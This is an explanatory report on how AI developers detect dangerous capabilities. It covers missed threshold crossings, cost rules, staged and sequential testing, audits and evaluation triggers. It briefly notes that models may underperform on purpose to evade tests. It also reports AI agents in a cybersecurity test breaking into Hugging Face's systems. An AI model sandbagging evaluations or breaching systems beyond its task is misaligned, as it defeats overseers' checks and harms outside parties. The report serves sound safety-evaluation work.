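A model may cross a capability threshold without triggering an alarm, however often the developer checks. This is called a false negative, or miss. A lower alarm level prevents some misses but causes more false alarms, so the best level depends on how likely a crossing is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Why a check misses a crossing

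| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model has the ability but happens to fail the questions in the test | Use more questions, and more varied ones |
| Wrong format | The model can't make valid tool calls or misreads the question | Try several formats and adapt the scaffold |
| Refusals | The model declines to answer | Test a version trained to refuse less |
| Too few attempts | The model succeeds only once in hundreds of tries | Sample more, or fine-tune briefly |
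| Wrong skill | The check measures something the dangerous task doesn't require | Test the dangerous task itself, or a piece of it |
| Late arrival | The ability, or a better way of eliciting it, appears after the check | Lower the alarm level and test again later |

The risk of missing a warning by chance is the easiest to calculate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives dangerous help 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that does so 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time. Keeping the chance of a full pass below 5% takes 299 prompts for the first model and 2,995 for the second. Real test sets need to be larger because they often contain many prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between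 answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Adding tasks to a test doesn't help if the model fails for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. A base model that can't produce a valid tool call will fail every task that requires one, whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that low benchmark scores can come from incidental failures like this one.

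Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions small changes to a model's weights or internal activations as a way to avoid underestimating it. Outside testers often can't use these methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that they often get limited access and little time, and argues that wider access could reduce false negatives.

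Testing the wrong skill is harder to notice, because the check may work well for what it measures. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared the questions in a set of common benchmarks with the dangerous capabilities that concern European regulators, and found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a substitute task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the same skill. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model unable to think up new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested.

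A dangerous capability can arrive late through new techniques as well as further training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since users often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. A developer can also watch for a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict whether there will be a gap between the two, or how long it will be.

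### What each mistake costs

The harm from a missed warning depends on which safeguards the developer would otherwise have applied. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If checks miss a High model, the developer could therefore release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If the model is Critical, the developer could also run it internally with too little monitoring and security.

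OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened the protection of the model's weights and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training and evaluation runs. Further tests confirmed that the model was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). If the early tests had given no warning, Astra would have gone without some of these protections for at least a few more weeks.

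Weak protection during development can harm outsiders. That summer, in a separate incident that didn't involve Astra, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A false alarm uses up staff time and computing, and it causes delay. A deep assessment takes days to weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the most realistic kind, a simulation of large parts of an attack, as too resource-intensive to run on every model. Any precautions the developer takes while it waits for the results add to the burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Many of the workloads OpenAI paused were still waiting to restart eleven days after the alarm. OpenAI also paused some training for two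 weeks, but mainly because of the Hugging Face incident, so that pause isn't a fair measure of the delay an alarm causes.

Frequent false alarms can also teach staff to ignore real ones, which has the same result as if the check had missed the capability. In one of the testing failures listed in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), a team under deadline pressure dismisses a warning as a false positive, then spends its remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

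### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the result of the cheap check. Full elicitation costs E, and a miss costs M. A developer that orders elicitation pays E whatever the outcome. One that skips it pays M with probability p, an average of p × M. Elicitation is therefore worth ordering when p × M is greater than E, or:

p > E / M

M is the average harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus what the safeguards cost. It is usually much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe. If a model without safeguards had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and safeguards would have prevented it at little cost, M would be about $1 billion.

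Kaur derives nearly the same rule for deciding whether to release a model. Under this rule, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. When crossings are rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the two rules give almost the same cutoff.

The simple rule assumes that elicitation always reveals a crossing and that the developer can then prevent the harm. If elicitation reveals a crossing with probability d, and safeguards then prevent a share a of the harm, the rule becomes:

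p > E / (d × a × M)

With d at 80% and a at 50%, a cutoff of 0.5% rises to 1.25%. Poor elicitation and weak safeguards thus make ordering elicitation less worthwhile, even though they make the model more dangerous. A developer in this position should improve its elicitation methods and safeguards rather than treat the higher cutoff as reassurance.

The rule also assumes that nobody would otherwise discover the crossing in time. If a later test would reveal it, M includes only the harm that could happen before then.

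### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a miss costs 200 times as much as full elicitation, so the cutoff is 1/200, or 0.5%. The cheap check catches 80% of crossings (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of models below the threshold (its specificity). The remaining input is the prior, the probability of a crossing before the developer sees the check's result. The table shows the results for 1,000 models at two priors.

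| | Prior of 2% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings that raise an alarm | 16 | 40 |
| Crossings missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 95 |
| Models correctly cleared | 882 | 855 |
| Risk after a clean check | 4/886 = 0.45% | 10/865 = 1.2% |
| Risk after an alarm | 16/114 = 14% | 40/135 = 30% |

With a prior of 2%, the risk after a clean check is just under the cutoff, so the developer can skip elicitation. With a prior of 5%, the remaining risk is more than twice the cutoff, so the developer should still run elicitation.

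A clean result from this check divides the odds of a crossing by 4.5. That is enough to bring them below the cutoff at the lower prior, where they must be divided by about 4.1, but not at the higher one, where they must be divided by about 10.5. The check can affect the decision only if the prior is between about 0.06% and 2.2%. Below that range, even an alarm wouldn't justify elicitation, and above it, even a clean result wouldn't justify skipping it.

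### Moving the alarm level

The developer can often make the check useful at a higher prior by lowering the alarm level. Signal detection theory offers a simple way to calculate the effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses it to analyze how well people catch errors in AI systems' work, but the mathematics is the same here. It assumes that the scores of models above and below the threshold form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is:

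d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. The check in the worked case has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. Moving the alarm level doesn't change d′, so each level of sensitivity corresponds to one false-alarm rate. The table gives the average loss per model, counting one round of elicitation as 1 and a miss as 200.

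| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cost at a prior of 2% | Cost at a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.91 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 100% (elicit every model) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a prior of 5%, using the original alarm level costs more than twice as much as eliciting every model. Lowering the level until the check catches 99% of crossings makes the check worth using again, saving 30%. But more than half of the models below the threshold then trigger an alarm. Staff need to know this in advance so that they treat alarms as routine orders for more tests and don't start ignoring them.

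These figures are too optimistic if the check can't detect some crossings. Suppose one in ten models that cross the threshold scores zero, because it can't handle the format or because the check tests the wrong skill. No useful alarm level would catch these models. At a prior of 5%, missing them would cost an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1.00 per model, which is as much as eliciting every model. A developer should therefore address these causes before adjusting the alarm level.

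### Where the numbers could come from

Developers can measure the cost of elicitation from their own records. The prior probability that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is much harder to estimate, because few models have done so. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, and one case is too few for a base rate. Past models are also a poor guide to a more capable new one. Forecasts could be used instead, but Barnett and Thiergart found no track record for such forecasts in 2024, and they doubt there will be enough generations of models to establish a track record before dangerous models arrive.

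Even full elicitation may not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but describes this judgment as somewhat uncertain. If the model were above the threshold, a cheap check that raised no alarm would have missed it, but the developer would record the result as a correct clearance. The developer's estimate of the check's sensitivity would leave out that miss and could be too high.

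Kaur recommends measuring sensitivity with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The tester also needs to know how often the procedure raises an alarm on acceptable models. If it raises an alarm on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a result of no alarm divides the odds of danger by 9. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, the same result divides the odds by only 1.5.

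A positive control can still overestimate how well a test works, because a reference model trained to answer openly doesn't show whether the test can catch a model that underperforms on purpose. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* raises a similar concern about planting known errors to test human checkers and recommends using new cases that independent judges have classified.

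A developer that has confirmed that a model crossed a threshold could also run its cheap checks on the model's saved checkpoints, then fully elicit them to find out when the crossing happened. This would give useful evidence about that training run, but the checkpoints are too closely related to count as independent crossings. Lower thresholds would provide more examples. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, since February 2026, but a check that catches High models may not catch Critical ones.

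There appears to be no published estimate of how often a cheap check catches a dangerous capability that full elicitation would confirm. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The closest published evidence is Apollo Research's study of its early scheming tests, which reported miss rates relative to another set of tests rather than full elicitation.

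Bova and colleagues instead offer a theoretical model that places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests detect it at a rate k per unit. If an AI system is w units above the threshold and k is constant over that range, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−k × w). In one of their illustrations, tests with a rate of 0.5 miss a system five units above the threshold about 8% of the time. If the rate drops to 0.1 after the first unit because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. Developers therefore need tests well above the threshold as well as near it. The rates are invented, however, and they say that real ones are difficult to infer from published evaluations, which typically report the share of tasks or responses rather than the chance of catching a dangerous system.

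### If nobody can price a miss

A more basic objection is that nobody can credibly estimate the harm from a missed warning. Such an estimate would have to account for who would misuse the model, whether they would succeed and how much damage they would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that developers can't yet rely on such risk estimates to make decisions, though the estimates can help them choose capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum likewise reports that there is no agreed method for turning the results of attack simulations, even realistic ones, into estimates of real-world risk.

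The developer can decide using only a lower bound on the average cost of a miss, which is much easier to estimate than the exact cost. In the worked case, a clean check at a prior of 5% leaves a risk of 1.2%, so elicitation is worthwhile if a miss would cost more than about 87 times as much as elicitation. If elicitation costs $3 million, that threshold is about $260 million. The developer can also use cautious values for the other inputs. For example, if the true sensitivity might be as low as 50%, using that value raises the risk after a clean check to 2.8% and lowers the threshold to about 35 times the cost of elicitation.

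Bounds are less helpful when the worst outcome is human extinction. Some people would rate that outcome as so bad that the cutoff falls almost to zero, and the rule would require full elicitation for nearly every checkpoint. No developer has the staff for that, so developers would still have to decide which checkpoints to test first.

A developer can also choose a tolerable miss rate without putting a value on misses or false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* shows how to calculate the d′ a check would then need. To miss 1% of crossings with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a check needs a d′ of 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61. The check in the worked case has a d′ of only 2.12, so the developer would have to improve it or accept false alarms on 58% of models below the threshold.

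Choosing a fixed miss rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with running full elicitation. With a 5% prior probability of a crossing, a developer using that check would choose a 1% miss rate if it considered a miss about 280 times as bad as running elicitation. The same miss rate also leaves ten times as many undetected crossings when the prior is 20% as when it is 2%. A developer can avoid this by fixing the tolerated risk per model (the prior times the miss rate), but that requires an estimate of the prior.

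Some developers use a rule without numbers. A safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* requires in-depth tests whenever preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". This rule is cautious only if the developer is strict about what counts as ruling something out. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind a clean result before using it as evidence of safety. A developer that hasn't measured its check's sensitivity would then have to decide from the prior alone. In the worked case, it would run full elicitation at a prior of either 2% or 5%, since both are above the 0.5% cutoff.

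## Testing in stages during a training run

A low alarm level catches more crossings of the capability threshold, but it also sends many checkpoints below the threshold to full elicitation. Developers can avoid much of this extra elicitation by testing in stages. They run a cheap check on every checkpoint, then a middle test, such as repeated sampling or a short fine-tuning run, on those that raise an alarm. Only checkpoints that raise an alarm again go on to full elicitation.

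### How errors combine across stages

A model above the threshold reaches full elicitation only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 90% of crossings and their errors are independent, the two together catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For the two to catch 95%, each would have to catch 97.5%.

The cheap check can have a very low alarm level because its false alarms lead only to a middle test. The table shows what happens to 1,000 checkpoints, 50 of which are above the threshold, when the cheap check from the previous section's worked case is used at three alarm levels. The middle test flags 90% of the checkpoints above the threshold and 10% of the others.

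| Cheap check's sensitivity | Cheap check's false-alarm rate | Middle tests | Full elicitations | Crossings that reach full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 235 | 60 | 81% |
| 95% | 32% | 352 | 73 | 86% |
| 99% | 58% | 601 | 100 | 89% |

If a middle test takes a twentieth as much work as full elicitation, the bottom row takes about as much work as 130 full elicitations, plus the cheap checks. Eliciting every checkpoint would take 1,000. The bottom row catches four more crossings than the top row for the work of about 58 more full elicitations, or roughly 14 per extra crossing. That is well worth it if avoiding a miss is worth 200 elicitations, as in the worked case. Lowering the cheap check's alarm level further would add little, because the middle test would still miss 10% of the crossings that reached it.

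It makes little difference here whether the two stages miss the same crossings. If each stage catches 90% of crossings, the pair catches 90% when their misses overlap completely and 80% when they don't overlap at all. Overlap matters much more when a developer runs several checks and acts on any alarm.

### Repeating a check

Suppose a developer runs a check with 95% specificity on 20 checkpoints, all below the threshold. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a specificity of 99.74% on each check. For the check in the worked case, raising the alarm level enough to reach that specificity would cut sensitivity from 68% to 25%. It is better to accept the false alarms and use the middle test to identify them.

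Repetition should also reduce misses, to the extent that the checks fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of crossings would all miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three miss for one shared reason, such as a tool-call format that the model can't produce, they may still miss 20% together. Even if the format causes all three to miss only 15% of crossings, and their other misses are independent, together they miss just over 15%. A developer with two checks that depend on the same format would therefore gain more from adding a check in a different format than from adding another in the same one.

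### Wald's test

Each stage can also use fewer questions. A test of fixed length wastes questions on checkpoints that are clearly above or below the alarm level. The classic alternative, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), is to check the evidence after every result and stop as soon as it is strong enough in either direction.

Suppose the middle test gives a checkpoint one attempt at each of a series of randomly chosen tasks. The developer wants to clear checkpoints that solve 10% of such tasks and raise an alarm on those that solve 30%. It will accept a false-alarm rate α of 5% and a miss rate β of 1%. After each attempt, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results so far would be at the two success rates:

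Λ = (probability of the results at 30%) / (probability of the results at 10%)

The ratio Λ starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The tester raises an alarm when Λ reaches 1/α = 20 and clears the checkpoint when Λ falls to β = 0.01. If the first three attempts succeed, Λ reaches 27 and the tester raises an alarm. If the first 19 fail, Λ falls to 0.008 and the tester clears the checkpoint. After 50 attempts, the tester would raise an alarm at 12 or more successes, clear the checkpoint at 5 or fewer, and otherwise continue.

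On average, this test needs about 20 attempts for a checkpoint that solves 30% of tasks and a little under 40 for one that solves 10%. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates needs 60 to 70. The saving mostly disappears for a checkpoint that solves about 19%, which takes 50 to 60 attempts on average and sometimes far more.

Wald proposed slightly different boundaries, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), which many people still use. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that these don't guarantee both error rates. Wald's boundaries would be exact only if the ratio landed on one of them, but it usually jumps past, as when a third success takes it from 9 to 27. The boundaries 1/α and β do guarantee both rates but require a few more observations.

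### Looking at the data at any moment

Each early look at the results with an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect in systems where one AI model continuously grades another's answers. A common way to check whether the grading model has changed is to rerun an ordinary test, with a nominal error rate of 5%, every time a new result arrives. This gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams of results in which nothing had changed.

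Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and makes a series of bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 (Ville's inequality). The tester can therefore look after every result, stop for any reason, and reject the hypothesis if the stake has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

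For a safety decision, the developer should bet against the hypothesis that the checkpoint is above the alarm level, and clear the checkpoint only if the stake grows large enough. In the example, the stake is 1/Λ, and the developer clears the checkpoint when the stake reaches 100, which is equivalent to Wald's lower boundary. If time runs out first, the checkpoint remains uncleared.

Developers can also get a running range for the score itself. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, place a separate bet against every possible score and keep the scores whose bets haven't yet reached 1/α. With α at 5%, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true score throughout the test. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, convert an existing fixed-length test into one that can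 stop early. After each result, the tester calculates the probability that the complete test would reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis holds for all the remaining data, and stops once that probability is high enough.

### Measured savings

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied sequential testing to the published results of 206 models that process both images and text. They examined the results in batches and used a stricter cutoff at each look to keep the total error rate at 5%. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points used only 20% of the full benchmark.

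Their most relevant experiment resembles the early stage of a staged design. They dropped 86 models early because their scores were clearly below 60 points, and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full testing budget, compared with 50% when they measured every model that precisely.

Sequential testing usually saved at least 60% of the work when two models were more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, found the same limitation. A developer will therefore save much less on checkpoints near the alarm level than on those far from it. Testing in stages can also take longer, because the tester has to wait for the results of one batch before deciding whether to run the next.

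Similar rules can reduce the computation needed for repeated sampling. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes methods that stop a model from writing more answers once the leading answer has settled. In one experiment on competition mathematics, accuracy was 8.2 points higher than with best-of-N sampling, on a 61.7% smaller budget. Wald's test worked well in practice for deciding when to stop, although its error guarantee doesn't hold in this setting.

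### When the model changes during the test

Evidence from old checkpoints can be misleading because a model in training keeps changing, unlike the quantity measured in a standard trial. If the developer in the example carried one likelihood ratio through the whole run, 15 failures at an early checkpoint would bring Λ down to 0.023. If the model then improved to a 30% success rate, the test would need about 44 more attempts to raise an alarm, compared with about 20 from a fresh start. Had there been 19 early failures instead, the test would have ended and cleared the model while it was still in training.

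The task is closer to detecting a change, for which E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM) in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its formula:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln λₙ)

Here λₙ is the likelihood ratio for the newest results alone, and W₀ is 0. Results typical of the lower success rate reduce W, but it can't fall below zero, so a long history of failure doesn't count against later successes. The tester raises an alarm when W reaches a limit b. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) explains that this amounts to starting a new Wald test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of those tests does.

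In this invented run, each checkpoint attempts ten new tasks, and the two success rates are again 10% and 30%. The limit is 4.6.

| Checkpoint | Tasks solved out of 10 | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.26 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.80 (alarm) |

Several good results close together set off the alarm. No single result in the table is remarkable, since a model that solves 10% of tasks would solve three or more out of ten about 7% of the time.

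Raising the limit, b, makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If the model never improves, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eᵇ checkpoints, or about 100 in this example. If the success rate jumps to 30%, the average delay before the alarm is about b divided by the expected rise in W per checkpoint, 4.6/1.54, or about three checkpoints. Allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints on average would raise b to 6.9 and the delay to four or five checkpoints. A rise to only 20% would take roughly three times as long to detect as a rise to 30%.

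The basic method assumes a jump between two known success rates, but a model's ability may rise gradually or unevenly. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a version that needs only an upper limit on the average before the change and a higher average worth detecting afterwards. They tested it on a basketball team's winning and losing margins. They set it to detect a change from an average of −1 or worse to better than +1, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, and it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season. This version suits a training run better because the results don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution. The tester should still draw new tasks for each checkpoint, because a model that has learned one task could solve it every time and make narrow progress look general.

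A developer also needs a separate total for each dangerous subject. In Li's experiments, averaging over all topics hid a decline confined to one topic at every budget, but monitoring topics separately revealed it. Keeping more totals produces more false alarms, so the developer has to raise the limit. With five subjects, adding ln 5, or 1.6, to b keeps the overall false-alarm rate about the same and delays detection by roughly one more checkpoint.

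Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change detection for models already in use, but notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn, as a model in training always does. A detector's settings may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum rule, developed on GPT-4o-mini, for detecting when long conversations are going off course. Applied unchanged to two other models, the rule detected 6 of 18 such conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A developer should therefore expect to recalibrate the method for each new model.

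### Choosing questions to suit the checkpoint

Early checkpoints fail nearly all hard questions and late ones answer nearly all easy ones, so a fixed test contains many questions with predictable results. Adaptive testing, which schools use for some exams, chooses each question according to the answers so far. It usually relies on a formula for the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly:

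p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, p, rises with ability. The information a question provides is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. A question the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides about a fifth as much.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested this on real training runs in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions, then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. On MMLU, their method predicted performance on a related benchmark better than random questions did, and its scores fluctuated less from checkpoint to checkpoint, with one-fiftieth as many questions. When they stopped testing as soon as the estimate was precise enough, one model needed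 about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway.

The method is weakest when a model is the first to gain a dangerous skill, which is when a safety team most needs it. If none of the earlier models could answer a set of questions, the formula gives all those questions the same maximum difficulty and can't distinguish finer levels of ability above that point. Ling and colleagues also warn that questions chosen using older models' results may not suit stronger models.

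Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes narrowed the range of possible scores faster than their adaptive rules did. The rules depended on predictions of which questions the new model would get right, and errors in those predictions slowed the rules down. A developer could use adaptive questions to follow progress and include some random ones in case the predictions are wrong.

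### Random audits

The only direct way to estimate how many crossings the stages miss is to fully elicit a random sample of the checkpoints that raised no alarm. If a developer audits a share f of them and finds m crossings, then:

estimated missed crossings = m / f

estimated sensitivity = confirmed crossings after alarms / (confirmed crossings after alarms + m / f)

Suppose 200 checkpoints from several training runs produce 40 alarms, and full elicitation confirms 18 crossings among them. The developer then audits 16 of the other 160 checkpoints, or 10%, and finds one crossing. Scaling up gives an estimate of 10 missed crossings and a sensitivity of 18/28, or 64%. Because the estimate rests on a single discovery, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 95%. Even so, the developer has learned that its checks can miss a crossing and can investigate why.

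Audits that find no checkpoint above the threshold are reassuring only if there are many of them. After 16 such audits, up to 17% of the checkpoints without alarms could still be above the threshold (at 95% confidence). It takes 59 to bring that limit below 5%. Spreading the audits over several runs gives more information, because checkpoints from the same run are very similar.

The developer can improve the estimate by auditing more often where a miss seems likely, such as just below the alarm level or after a change in training data. It must then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it audits 40% of the checkpoints near the alarm level and 5% of the rest, a crossing in the first group counts as 2.5 and a crossing in the second counts as 20. Every checkpoint needs some chance of selection, including those that scored zero, because the test format may have caused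 the low score.

Li's monitoring system shows why the choice shouldn't depend entirely on the cheap check. A cheap AI judge scored every answer, while a stronger one scored a random share that rose as evidence of a problem accumulated:

share = minimum + (1 − minimum) × (evidence so far / evidence needed for an alarm)

This cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge score everything, though it took longer to detect a problem. Another rule in the comparison used predictions from the cheap judge to decide when to call the strong one. When the cheap judge rated bad answers too highly, that rule didn't call the strong judge to check them.

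Factories have long used random audits in a similar way. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector examines every item until a set number in a row have no defects, then examines only a random fraction. If the inspector finds a defect, he or she goes back to examining every item. An AI developer could elicit more checkpoints after an audit finds a threshold crossing that the cheap checks missed. But the developer may manage only a few full elicitations per run, far fewer than the thousands of items a factory can inspect.

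## When full elicitation should be triggered

A developer can order full elicitation when a check during training raises an alarm, on a schedule, or in response to an event. There are five main kinds of trigger point.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Steady gains from larger runs and better pretraining methods | Gains from a little specialized data or from new scaffolds |
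| Elapsed time | Gradual improvement in tools, prompts and fine-tuning, even for an unchanged model | Fast progress between two dates |
| Cheap-check score | Unplanned gains from any source, if the check measures the relevant skill | Abilities the check can't bring out, and anything above its ceiling |
| Change of training stage or data | Jumps that follow a planned change | Jumps within a stage, and changes that nobody thought important |
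| New elicitation method | Abilities that a finished model had all along | Methods that attackers keep secret |

Triggering tests by effective compute works well for ordinary growth, but a model can improve a lot with hardly any extra compute. Midtraining added less than 2% to the text Olmo 3 had trained on, so it would not have triggered a test under a rule of testing at every doubling. Yet the same kind of stage quadrupled an older Olmo model's score on writing procedures. Compute triggers also leave long gaps late in training. In a steady 60-day run, the doublings come on days 15, 30 and 60, so nothing triggers a test between day 30 and the end. Adding a test at each change of stage would fill part of that gap.

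The last trigger, a better elicitation method, works only if someone looks for new methods. A developer could test each promising scaffold or fine-tuning recipe on a harmless benchmark and repeat full elicitation if the new method clearly beats the old one. This trigger comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### Why raw compute is a late trigger

Suppose a developer's last model passed full elicitation, and the developer's rule requires a new test once a model has used four times as much raw compute as that one. If the next model's training recipe is three times as efficient, effective compute will have grown 12-fold by the time of the test. This gap between raw and effective compute arises mainly between models, because a new run starts with all the improvements made since the last one. Within a run that keeps the same recipe, the two rise together.

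An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) helps to estimate the delay. If raw compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. If raw compute still grows threefold a year in the faster case, as in the table, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold.

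| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for effective compute to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time for raw compute to grow fourfold | 15 months | 15 months |
| Growth in effective compute between raw-compute triggers | 16-fold | 256-fold |

If the rate of progress doubles, triggers based on effective compute come twice as often, while triggers based on raw compute stay 15 months apart, however much the models improve in between. That doubling is hypothetical, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so developers can't assume that the rate will stay constant.

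Effective compute is harder to measure, though. The developer must estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new model, and an estimate from pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for such limits. Perplexity would reflect a more efficient pretraining recipe without any adjustment, but it also leaves out reinforcement learning.

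### How early the alarm has to sound

Suppose a model would cross the capability threshold at 100 units of effective compute with today's elicitation methods. If methods discovered later are equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute, a model trained with 20 units will eventually be able to do the same things. The developer therefore has to act before training reaches 20 units.

The spacing of the checks adds another factor. Suppose the developer checks at every doubling of effective compute and sets the alarm at 20 units. A model checked at 19 units raises no alarm, and the next check comes at 38. With the alarm at 10 units, a model that just avoids it at 9.9 reaches its next check at 19.8, which is still in time. In general:

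alarm point = threshold / (growth between checks × gain from later elicitation)

Here that is 100 / (2 × 5) = 10 units, so the alarm has to sound a factor of ten early.

Both factors could be larger. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and people can combine several of them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for developers that trail the leading companies, uses a fourfold interval between full tests. At that spacing the required margin is 4 × 5, or 20. The margin must be larger still if training continues during the test. If a cheap check triggers full elicitation on day 28 of a steady run and elicitation takes two weeks, the model will have had 1.5 times as much training by the time the results arrive, and a margin of ten becomes 15. Pausing the run avoids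 this but leaves expensive hardware idle.

A factor of ten is about a year of progress if growth is ninefold a year, and about six months if it is 81-fold. If a developer's models are within a factor of ten of the threshold, nearly every check would raise an alarm, so the developer might as well schedule full elicitation for every major model and use cheap checks to look for surprises between scheduled tests.

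The developer also has to convert the margin into a score. A tenfold margin in compute is 3.3 doublings, so if a check's score rises 6 points per doubling, the alarm level would be 20 points below the score expected at the threshold. Often this conversion isn't possible, because a model that far below the threshold still scores at chance. Fine-tuning can reveal some abilities earlier, but Snell and colleagues' best forecasts started from models with about a quarter of the compute, so they covered only a fourfold margin.

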